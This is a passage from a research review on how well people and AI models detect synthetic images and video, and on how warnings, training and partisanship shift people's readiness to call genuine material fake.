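If 11% of the items in a feed are fake, multiplying the odds that an item is real by 5.6 raises a viewer's confidence in it from 89% to 98%. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises it only to 91%, so the viewer learns almost nothing by looking.

### What people know about their own ability

Poor detection is less dangerous if people know how poor it is. To measure this awareness, Xue and colleagues asked participants before the test to predict how many of the 18 clips they would judge correctly and where they would rank among 100 American adults. Participants also rated how certain they were after each clip.

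As a group, participants judged their own accuracy well. They predicted a score of 61.9%, felt 63.7% certain on average and scored 62.5%. But they underestimated other people, placing themselves 12.8 percentile points too high on average. That figure is slightly inexact because participants compared themselves with American adults in general, while the researchers ranked them only against each other.

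Although the averages were good, predictions were far off in both directions. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right but had predicted 59%, and the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right but had predicted 64%. Some of this is because the test was short. With only 18 clips, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points even if everyone had the same ability, and the actual figure was 13.7. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky as well as overconfident. Even so, people's predictions gave little indication of who would do well.

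Confidence in a particular judgement is more informative. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% when people chose 2 on a seven-point confidence scale to 82% when they chose 7. But people who chose 7, which meant "completely certain", were still wrong nearly one time in five. In the portrait study, participants who rated themselves as better detectors tended to score higher, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.38.

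Xue and colleagues also found that people whose certainty most exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips with family or friends. A one-standard-deviation increase in overconfidence was associated with a 0.33-point increase in willingness to share on a seven-point scale. More overconfident people were more willing to share clips they took to be camera footage and less willing to share those they took to be AI-generated, which is consistent with their acting more readily on their judgments. The study did not manipulate confidence, so it cannot show that overconfidence causes sharing.

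People can also misjudge their own bias. Li and colleagues asked participants which answer they tend to give when they cannot decide. In the group that judged everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of the group that judged war, disasters and similar subjects. Yet in the first round of the test, only about a third of all answers were "AI-generated", although half of the images were. Li and colleagues interpret the replies as a sign of a crisis of trust. The replies could equally show that people describe themselves as more suspicious than they are, which is a reason for caution about surveys of how much people distrust what they see.

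### Whether training helps

Mistakes by people who judge images for a living have consequences. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster led Network Rail to halt trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as background to a 2024 experiment with 32 intelligence analysts working for the US government.

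The analysts judged 40 images, took a 30-minute class and then judged another 40. The class taught them to look for specific defects, including distorted hands, waxy skin, impossible objects and inconsistent shadows, rather than giving a general warning that deepfakes exist. They also saw genuine photographs with flaws from compression or poor focus, so that they would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

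Participants became better at telling real from fake, with sensitivity (d′) rising by 0.36. They also became slightly more inclined to answer "fake" (the criterion moved by −0.12), but this shift was not statistically significant. With only 32 people, the experiment could have missed a modest shift, but the result compares well with earlier training. In a study of generated faces that Kamali and colleagues review, training raised the detection of fakes by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on genuine faces by 5 points.

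The paper's headline gains, 9 percentage points in overall accuracy and 14.2 points on genuine images, are harder to accept. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the class and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order. The reported gains come from a regression term for the interaction between order and phase (before or after the class). In this design, that term adds the difference in difficulty between the two sets before the class to the same difference after it. If set A were easier than set B, the term would be positive even if the class had taught the analysts nothing.

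Comparing results on the same set before and after the class avoids this problem. The published coefficients then imply a gain of 5 or 6 points overall, with about 8 points on AI images and 3 on genuine ones. These smaller gains fit the reported change in d′. Every analyst took the class, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although Tan and colleagues saw no improvement over 20 images among untrained people. The images came from generators available in 2024 or earlier, and some of the defects the class taught are less common now.

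### AI models as judges of authenticity

Tan and colleagues also gave all 1,400 of their images to four general-purpose AI models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None of the models classified a genuine photograph as synthetic, whereas people had done so 36% of the time. But the models detected only 32% to 58% of the fakes, and on average 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

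A verdict of "synthetic" from one of these models is therefore strong evidence, but a verdict of "real" can be almost no evidence at all. For the hardest generator, a "real" verdict multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by only about 1.06. Each model correctly judged the same 200 genuine photographs, but a perfect score on 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The score could also partly reflect training data, since many of the photographs came from public collections.

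The models' main weakness was their cut-off for calling an image synthetic. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its stated confidence to score how synthetic an image looked. Gemini 3 Flash scored a fake higher than a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Two of the other models also did better than people, while Qwen3-VL reached 61%. Users would not see this ability, because most of the models' confidence ratings were 6 or 7 out of 7.

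Kim and colleagues' August 2026 portrait benchmark shows that newer models can do much better on some material. Nineteen models judged the same faces that people had, with the help of four labelled examples. The best models from June 2026 only equalled adults in their twenties and thirties, but two models released the following month did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a d′ of 3.41, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties.

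Their criteria differed much more than those of the human age groups. The table shows two of the most one-sided models beside these two leaders. The last column shows how often each would be right in a feed where 11% of images were fake, if its error rates stayed the same.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Genuine portraits rejected | Criterion, c | Correct at 50% fakes | Correct at 11% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
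| Adults of all ages | 85% | 14% | about 0 | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 2% | +0.44 | 93% | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | −0.97 | 89% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | −1.10 | 64% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 2% | +1.45 | 58% | 90% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0% | 0% | – | 50% | 89% |

Kim and colleagues treat people's neutrality, their tendency to favor neither "genuine" nor "fake", as something the models have yet to match. Whether neutrality helps depends on how common fakes are. When fakes are rare, GPT-5.6 Sol's bias toward "genuine" is an advantage, while Claude Fable 5 would reject about 200 genuine portraits in every 1,000 images despite having the highest sensitivity. With so few fakes, Llama 4 Maverick would have excellent accuracy even though it misses four out of five of them.

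The models were also less consistent than their scores suggest. When the researchers changed the labelled examples over six runs, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, partly because of random variation between runs. The models' explanations were also poor evidence that their verdicts were right. A model that mentioned overly smooth skin was mostly restating its verdict that the image was fake, so it was more likely than usual to be right about a fake and far more likely to be wrong about a genuine photograph. The test images had been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. The newest models in the benchmark date from July 2026, so the ranking may already have changed.

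Qwen3-VL-235B was tested in both studies. It scored 87% on the portraits, about as well as a young adult, but detected only 32% of the fakes among the legal photographs and 1% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The gap must come from the images and the way the researchers set the task. The portraits came from older generators, and the model had labelled examples to learn from. A good score on older fakes is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will detect newer ones.

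Specialised detectors have the same problem, more severely. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such software with students at the University of Florida. On still faces, 2,203 students scored 49% and the better of two detectors scored 97%. On ten-second videos, 1,901 students scored 63% and the better detector scored 49%, because it called 86% of the genuine videos fake. These results alone don't establish that machines are generally better with stills and people with video.

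A more likely explanation is that the still-image detector was better suited to its test than the video detectors were to theirs. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator that leaves traces such detectors are good at finding, while neither video detector had trained on the collection that supplied the clips. By contrast, when Tan and colleagues tried three specialised still-image detectors on SLED-1400, they caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes, far fewer than people did. Detectors can also miss fakes that have been forwarded. In tests by Li and colleagues, a detector called SAFE caught 98% of AI images in their original form but under 1% after the images had passed through messaging and social media apps.

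If people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgments should help. Tan and colleagues checked whether people and models were right and wrong on the same images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. The true overlap between people and models is probably somewhat larger, because only two or three people judged a typical image, which adds noise that lowers the correlation.

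Asking several models adds little because their judgments are highly correlated. All four missed the same fake 39% of the time, compared with about 10% expected from independent judges with the same hit rates. Multiplying the models' likelihood ratios, as one would for independent witnesses, would greatly overstate the evidence.

People sometimes noticed things that the models missed. One synthetic photograph showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, and their explanations focused on natural lighting and texture. One participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of images, while the models were right and most people were wrong on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on another 15.2%, so someone who always knew which group to believe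 would still have misjudged those images.

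## Doubt that spreads to genuine material

Someone who has read about deepfakes, or watched a few, may start to doubt recordings in general. This is generalized skepticism if they call more items fake without getting better at telling fake items from genuine ones. To test for it, researchers need to show people both genuine and fake items and compare them with a group that received no warning. Many studies lack either the mix of items or the comparison group.

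*New article* (Chadwick, 2020) introduces an experiment in which Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a crude name. Two versions, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, ended with the insult. The third lasted 70 seconds and went on to reveal that the comedian Jordan Peele was impersonating Obama. They then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. Of those who saw the short versions, 35% and 37% answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. Another 15% and 16% said yes, about the same as the 17% who said yes after the reveal. The short clips therefore left people uncertain more often than deceived, although some may have been unsure only because they could not know what Obama said in private.

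Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that this uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media. Uncertain participants reported 0.175 points less trust on a four-point scale. But the researchers chose which video each person watched, not who became uncertain, so some other difference between certain and uncertain participants may explain the gap. The published coefficients imply that watching a short clip instead of the full video lowered trust by only about 0.01 points overall. The participants also didn't judge any genuine recordings, so the experiment cannot show whether doubt spreads to them.

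### Warnings about AI and misinformation

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested whether warnings make voters distrust all political videos. A general warning that deepfakes exist made people more likely to disbelieve the clips that came with it, whether the clips were genuine or fake. Participants could not tell an actor playing a politician from a deepfake of the same actor, so the warning did not help them decide which clip to suspect.

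In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity and criterion directly in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, such as a false report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another group watched a similar video about AI art, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether the event had happened. Four were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

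The disinformation video raised the odds of a "fake" answer by 16% compared with the control group. Someone who would otherwise answer "fake" half the time would do so about 4 percentage points more often. The effect did not differ significantly between genuine and false items. People who watched the art video gave slightly more "fake" answers than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across the whole sample, people could barely tell genuine items from false ones (d′ = 0.15). Neither video significantly improved this ability, which is unsurprising because neither gave advice on how to recognize AI content. In their comments, most people who saw the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

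These results fit generalized skepticism, but the statistical case is weak. The 16% figure comes from an analysis that treats about 7,200 answers as independent, although each participant gave eight. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the analysis probably overstates how certain the result is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a criterion for each person, the average was −0.07 in the control group, −0.19 in the art group and −0.22 in the disinformation group. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but the test could easily have missed a small effect, because four items of each kind give only a crude measure of one person's criterion.

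Tulin and colleagues also suggest that even the control group leaned toward "fake", perhaps because participants had seen warnings before the study. But the group's average did not differ significantly from zero, so the experiment does not establish that lean.

A larger study suggests the kind of message matters. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants read two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. The table shows how each kind of message changed average accuracy ratings in the United States, compared with a control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

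| Message | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasizes who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasizes the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – |
| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same coverage, noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

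Ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount, so it came closest to producing pure generalized skepticism. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims far more and were the only messages to significantly widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, no message widened the gap, and ordinary news coverage narrowed it. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant, perhaps because the sample there was younger.

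The American effects had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed participants again a week later. Most of the messages also didn't change people's trust in institutions such as journalism and science. A single message therefore seems to lower belief briefly rather than cause a lasting loss of trust, though repeated messages might have a more lasting effect. The study took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and used written claims, so it shows how people respond to warnings about misinformation in general rather than about synthetic media.

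### Doubt after seeing fakes

Watching AI videos may also make people suspicious, even without any warning. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 participants either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed all of them human-made videos. The group that had seen AI-generated videos reported more doubt about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgments, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated. Telling people that a video is synthetic may therefore keep them from being deceived by it but still leave them suspicious of the videos they see next.

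The later videos were all genuine, so the experiment cannot show whether people had become better at spotting fakes. It measured reported doubt and confidence, and someone can feel less sure that a video is genuine while still believing it. Some extra doubt was also reasonable, because a person who has just watched several AI videos has grounds to expect more. Wolf and colleagues' result is evidence that doubt can spread to genuine videos, but not that this doubt is excessive.

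Awareness of fakes may affect how people watch videos as well as what they believe. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked viewers' eye movements during real and AI-generated videos. It concludes that viewing behaviour changes once people know that videos can be fake, even when the one they are watching is real. Closer inspection does not necessarily mean that viewers disbelieve a video, and it might help them find flaws.

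Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested 1,080 British adults with clips of Tom Cruise. Among those given no warning, 34.1% of people who saw five genuine videos reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of people who saw four genuine videos and a deepfake. The deepfake did not make people more likely to report anything odd.

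A third group saw the same four genuine videos and deepfake after a warning that at least one of the five was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else. Among those who selected a single video, 60.7% chose a genuine one and 39.3% chose the deepfake. If they had chosen at random, only 20% of them would have been right, and the 21.6% for the whole group would have been about 11%, so they had some ability to recognize the fake.

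Another 45% of the warned group selected more than one video, so each of them rejected at least one genuine recording. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people more skeptical of all the videos. However, the words "at least one" invited multiple choices. The unwarned groups also did not have to pick out fakes, so the experiment cannot show how much of this suspicion came from the warning.

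A comparison within the unwarned groups gives better evidence of a difference in criterion. Among people who saw only genuine videos, about 41% of those who already knew about deepfakes reported something odd, compared with about 27% of those who did not know about them. When a deepfake was present, people who knew about deepfakes were not significantly more likely to report something odd. They seemed to be more suspicious but no better at detecting deepfakes, although they may also differ from other people in ways such as age.

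A label on one item may have a narrower effect than a general warning. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that such labels lower belief in the labelled item but have limited effects beyond it.

### Evidence against a general lean toward "fake"

People who judge news in experiments lean slightly toward disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results, and the average difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, but by only 0.32 standard deviations. Before weighting by study size, the average accuracy rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.60 for true news, which is 0.40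 too low, and 0.36 for false news, which is 0.36 too high.

The lean toward "fake" was stronger in studies that showed pictures with the headlines, at about 0.45 standard deviations, versus 0.23 for headlines alone. This could mean people have learned to distrust images. Pfänder and Altay think it may partly reflect distrust of social media, since many of the illustrated headlines looked like Facebook posts. AI is unlikely to explain much of the lean, because researchers used AI-written false news in only two of the 67 articles. A small lean toward "fake" in an experiment on AI warnings may therefore reflect a habit people already had when judging news.

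The choice of news items also affects whether participants lean toward belief or doubt. Most studies used false stories that fact-checkers had already selected, some of which may have been unusually easy to reject. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as news outlets published them, and their participants leaned toward belief.

In studies of synthetic media, participants often show no bias toward answering "fake" either. The criterion was close to zero in the portrait studies and in Xue and colleagues' test of everyday video clips. Tan and colleagues cite a large cross-country study by Frank and colleagues (2024), in which participants tended to mistake AI-generated images, audio and text for human-made work.

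Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, concluded that viewers were biased toward assuming that videos were synthetic, but their participants leaned slightly toward answering "real". The 87 participants judged 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated. They called 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the AI clips AI-generated, so fewer than half of all their answers were "AI". These rates give a d′ of about 0.53 and a criterion of about +0.09, where a positive criterion means a bias toward "real".

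Participants' bias varied with the subject of the clip. They called 52% of genuine nature footage AI-generated, far more than the average for real clips. They also caught some kinds of AI clip more often when the clips showed nature, which suggests that they were more suspicious of scenery in general. Someone can therefore show no bias on average and still doubt one kind of genuine material far too much.

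People also appear to reject genuine footage outside the laboratory. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes research on Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, where the most common deepfake-related misinformation was real media that users had labelled as deepfakes. This shows that false accusations were common in discussions of deepfakes, but not what share of genuine war footage people doubted. Ching and colleagues also reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found the results largely inconclusive, partly because many experiments did not compare deepfakes with other forms of misinformation.

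A long-term decline in trust would be harder to detect. The experiments described here followed people for two weeks at most, while a habit of doubt might develop over years of news stories and encounters with fakes. Asking the same survey question about trust in images every year could reveal the decline but not its cause, because trust in news was already falling before AI images became common. Researchers would also need to test people repeatedly on genuine and fabricated items to learn whether their judgment had changed along with their stated trust.

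### Teaching people without making them doubt everything

Some lessons improve detection of deepfakes without reducing trust in genuine images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans: written tips on common errors in AI images, the same tips with example pictures, a game about spotting errors, a practice task with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images. When participants then judged 15 images, the lessons raised accuracy on deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points, while trust in real images held steady.

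Most of Geissler and colleagues' lessons gave people specific errors to look for or let them practise, whereas Tulin and colleagues' videos described what AI could do but not how to recognize its output. Specific advice does not always prevent doubt about genuine images, though. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier work in which tips about deepfake images also made people worse at recognizing real ones. And if generators stop making the visible errors that a lesson describes, the lesson may become little more than a general warning.

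A similar dispute concerns "inoculation", which teaches people about manipulation techniques before they encounter misinformation. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes two earlier analyses that found it made people more suspicious of all news without helping them tell true from false. Supporters responded with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more likely to call news unreliable in general.

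The larger analysis is stronger evidence because it covers far more people and separates sensitivity from criterion. But according to Stafford, the 33 experiments came from proponents of inoculation, so independent tests would be valuable. The analysis also concerns misleading news, and learning to recognize an emotional or one-sided argument may not help people judge a realistic video.

### When more doubt is the right response

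Lowering the criterion is correct if the change matches a rise in the share of fakes. The viewer who grew more suspicious after months of news about deepfakes has a d′ of about 1.05. For that viewer, the best criterion falls from about 3.7 to 2.0 when the share of fakes rises from 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, the viewer should accept nearly everything as genuine.

The danger is that people become too suspicious for the setting they are in. Suppose that warnings push the same viewer from a neutral criterion, with 70% of fakes caught and 30% of genuine items rejected, to 80% and 42%. If 5% of 1,000 items are fake, the results are:

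| | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Genuine items rejected, out of 950 | 285 | 399 |
| Correct answers | 70% | 59% |
| Chance that an item called fake is fake | 11% | 9% |
| Chance that an item called genuine is genuine | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The viewer catches five more fakes but rejects 114 more genuine items. The viewer's "fake" verdicts become less reliable. The "genuine" verdicts become slightly more reliable, but almost everything in the feed was genuine to begin with. Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to make the same general point about content warnings, which can improve the detection of fakes while making people worse at recognizing genuine videos.

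Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error causes. Let p be the share of items that are fake. The warnings raise the hit rate by 10 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 12, so the number of extra genuine items rejected for each extra fake caught is

[(1 − p) ÷ p] × (0.12 ÷ 0.10)

The shift is worthwhile if missing a fake does more harm than rejecting that many genuine items.

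| Share of items that are fake | Correct before | Correct after | Genuine items rejected per extra fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 58% | 119 |
| 5% | 70% | 59% | 23 |
| 11% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 32% | 70% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 70% | 71% | 0.8 |

If missing a fake and doubting a genuine item are equally harmful, the extra suspicion does more good than harm only when more than about 55% of items are fake. It can be worthwhile at much lower rates when a missed fake would be very harmful. A news editor deciding whether to broadcast footage of a massacre might accept 23 false alarms to stop one fake, but someone scrolling through holiday videos has no reason to. Tulin and colleagues also note that more skepticism may be desirable during crises, when false information is more common.

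Doubt also does less harm if it leads people to check an item instead of rejecting it. In the 5% example, the viewer would have to check 439 items instead of 320, or about 24 more checks for each additional fake caught. That might be reasonable if a check takes a few seconds, but not if it takes half an hour.

### Raising trust in genuine material

Pfänder and Altay argue that, because most news is true, increasing people's acceptance of true news could improve their judgment more than reducing their belief in false news. If a reassuring message moved the suspicious viewer in the 5% example back to neutral, that viewer would accept 114 more genuine items and miss only five more fakes.

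But a message that only makes people more trusting leads them to accept more fakes as well as more genuine items, without helping them tell the two apart, just as a general warning leads them to reject more of both. Someone who accepted every item in that feed would be right 95% of the time but never catch a fake. Researchers therefore need to test trust-raising messages on fakes as well as genuine items, especially where one convincing fake could do great harm.

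Hoes and colleagues tried to protect trust in true claims, with disappointing results. They added a statement that misinformation is not widespread to a news report about it, expecting this to reduce skepticism. Readers in the United States and Poland still became more doubtful of true claims, by about as much as readers of the ordinary report. The researchers also hoped that tips on spotting bias would make people less suspicious than tips on spotting fake news, but the bias tips lowered belief in true claims in both countries. The changes may have been too subtle, since more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed them.

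Explaining a specific fake may work better than general reassurance. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, the version of the video that revealed the impersonation left fewer people uncertain about what Obama had said. But it did not reduce the share who believed he had insulted Trump, and the experiment did not test whether people became more willing to believe genuine videos.

Hoes and colleagues suggest that reassurance about misinformation might work better if it included a figure for how common misinformation is, because people told only that it is "not widespread" may still overestimate how common it is. For synthetic media, that figure varies by setting, so one from a setting with few fakes would make people too trusting in a setting with many.

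## Partisan differences in what people call fake

People judging a political recording usually know which side it would embarrass before they look for signs of forgery. Commenters on recordings from Sudan, for example, relied more on the source and their own politics than on signs of AI, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026).

Partisanship could affect which recordings people call fake in two ways. Supporters of every party may doubt recordings that hurt their own side, and supporters of one party may call more recordings fake regardless of which side is hurt. An experiment that used only clips embarrassing to Republicans could not distinguish these effects, because either could lead Republicans to reject more of the clips than Democrats would.

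### Genuine videos that embarrass a party

Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020 for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). In the first, some participants saw a mock Facebook feed containing an invented scandal about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the second, the same people tried to tell which of eight news videos were deepfakes.

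Party made a large difference to how people judged the genuine clips. The table shows the share of people who thought each clip was authentic. The figures come from an early version of the paper, as quoted by the journalism site Nieman Lab.

| Genuine clip | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president | 22% | 58% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrong | 87% | 51% |
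| Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 | 60% | 82% |

For two of the clips, WashU gives slightly lower figures from a later version: 20% and 50% for Obama, and 58% and 81% for Trump on COVID-19.

In the early figures, the parties differed by 36 percentage points on each of the two embarrassing clips, in opposite directions. Averaged over the two clips, 54.5% of each party's supporters accepted them as authentic. Own-side doubt was therefore strong, while overall doubt was the same in both parties. Two clips are far too few to rule out a difference in overall doubt, but they show that a large partisan gap can exist without one. The COVID-19 clip shows that people can also doubt footage that makes an opponent look good.

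Republicans and Democrats judged the deepfakes about equally well and differed only on genuine clips. This means that people are worse at telling genuine clips from deepfakes when their own side is the target. If partisans simply became more willing to call a clip fake when it hurts their side, they should also catch more deepfakes.

Memory may explain this. Republicans may have been more likely to remember the Obama clip from the news, and Democrats the Tim Cook clip, whereas nobody could remember news reports of an event that never happened. Barari and colleagues point out that the genuine clips made headlines in both left- and right-leaning outlets, which should have made them familiar to everyone. But outlets may have given the clips very different amounts of coverage, so they may not have been equally familiar to both parties.

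The content of the deepfakes may also have limited partisan differences, since the parties cannot differ much when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Of the participants, 89% correctly identified a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% identified one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax. In the first experiment, however, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the fabricated scandal.

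Nieman Lab suggests that some participants used "fake" to mean "unfair". A Democrat might accept that Trump gave the COVID-19 address but think it misrepresents how he handled the pandemic. Researchers could test this by asking separately whether the event happened and whether the clip gives a fair impression.

### Political images and headlines

Photographs produce a similar pattern. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a preregistered experiment, 1,800 participants judged images from a pool of 40 that had circulated on social media. Half the images were AI-generated and half authentic, and the researchers balanced images favoring Democrats against images favoring Republicans. Participants identified 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the authentic ones. They often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their partisan views.

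These rates give a d′ of about 1.27 and a criterion of about −0.27, which means people leaned toward answering "fake". Participants in the portrait studies had a criterion near zero. Political subjects may make people more suspicious, but the choice of images could also explain the difference.

Participants who knew more about generative AI were better mainly at spotting synthetic images. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better at identifying both synthetic and authentic images. The experiment did not vary participants' knowledge or open-mindedness, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that teaching people about AI may do little to stop them rejecting genuine photographs for political reasons.

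The most detailed measurements come from written headlines. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, studied supporters and opponents of Donald Trump during his 2020 campaign. The researchers wrote the fake headlines themselves, including one about Trump beating a chess grandmaster. They told participants that the study was about memory and communication, so that people would not be on the lookout for fake news. Participants rated how likely each story was to be true on a five-point scale. The researchers explored the data from one sample first, then tested their predictions on a larger one. Their published model implies these average ratings in the larger sample:

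| | Suits the reader's side | Hurts the reader's side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real headlines | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Fake headlines | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

People found fake headlines that favored their side more believable than real headlines that hurt it. The partisan gap was also somewhat larger for real headlines, which Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes as resistance to inconvenient truths. A smaller experiment, *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), similarly found partisan gaps of 1.39 points for real news and 1.15 for fake news.

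The extra bias against real news may stem more from its plausibility than from its truth. In the first sample, Schwalbe and colleagues found a partisan gap of 1.17 points for real headlines, 1.20 for the milder fake headlines and 0.88 for the most outlandish ones. The outlandish headlines account for the whole difference between real and fake. Party affiliation has less influence when hardly anyone finds a story credible. A convincing deepfake of a plausible event might divide partisans as much as a genuine recording.

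The real and fake headlines also differed in subject. All the real ones concerned Trump's policies and performance as president, while nine of the 12 fake ones concerned his personal morality. In the first sample, the partisan gap was larger for fake headlines about performance than for those about morality, but this difference did not appear reliably in the second.

Schwalbe and colleagues applied signal detection theory to the larger sample and found that most of the partisan effect was in the criterion, which measures how reluctant people were to call a headline fake. The criterion was about +0.37 for headlines that suited the reader's side and −0.33 for those that hurt it, a difference of 0.70. Sensitivity, the ability to tell fake headlines from real ones, differed by only about 0.10. Each person rated just eight political headlines, so the individual estimates are rough, but these figures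 are averages over 862 people.

Pfänder and Altay compared how people judged political news that agreed or conflicted with their views in 31 samples. People were more skeptical of conflicting news by 0.78 standard deviations, but they were not significantly worse at telling true from false. For news that agreed with their views, they showed no significant lean toward belief or doubt. The partisan bias in these experiments was therefore mainly too much doubt about conflicting news.

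### Whether one party doubts more overall

People on the left and right seem about equally prone to judge news by whether it suits their side. Schwalbe and colleagues measured how much more strongly people believed convenient fake headlines than inconvenient real ones. In the larger sample, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations for both Trump's supporters and his opponents. In the first sample, it was 0.37 for supporters and 0.52 for opponents. But among people with equally strong views, moderate and strong supporters showed more bias than opponents on most of a wider set of measures, including one-sided news habits and trust in their own side's media.

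The two parties could be equally biased toward their own side in what they doubt and still differ in how much they doubt overall. The most direct test with deepfakes is *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), in which 204 participants judged whether videos of President Biden were genuine or deepfakes. Participants distinguished the two well, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 2.84, but leaned strongly toward answering "deepfake". Neither sensitivity nor that lean differed significantly by party.

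The data were about five times as likely if the parties were equal in sensitivity as if they differed, which is reasonable evidence that they were equal. For the lean toward "deepfake", the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the parties were equal, which is hardly evidence either way. Because the study used only one politician, Biden, it also can't separate general doubt from partisan doubt. If Republicans doubted more overall but Democrats had an extra reason to doubt clips that embarrassed Biden, the differences could cancel out.

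In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) asked 500 Americans to judge 140 headlines. Democrats showed greater sensitivity, meaning they were better at telling true from false, but this does not mean that they were more skeptical.

The mix of headlines can also create a party difference where none exists. Of the 70 false headlines, 54 favored Republicans and 16 Democrats. Of the 70 true ones, 31 favored Republicans and 39 Democrats. Suppose nobody could tell true from false, and everyone accepted 60% of headlines that favored their party and 40% of the rest. Democrats would then get 53% right and Republicans 47%. Democrats would also call 52% of the headlines false, compared with 48% for Republicans, so they would appear more accurate and more skeptical. To guard against this, Dobbs and colleagues repeated their analyses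 with 64 headlines, with 16 true and 16 false ones favoring each party.

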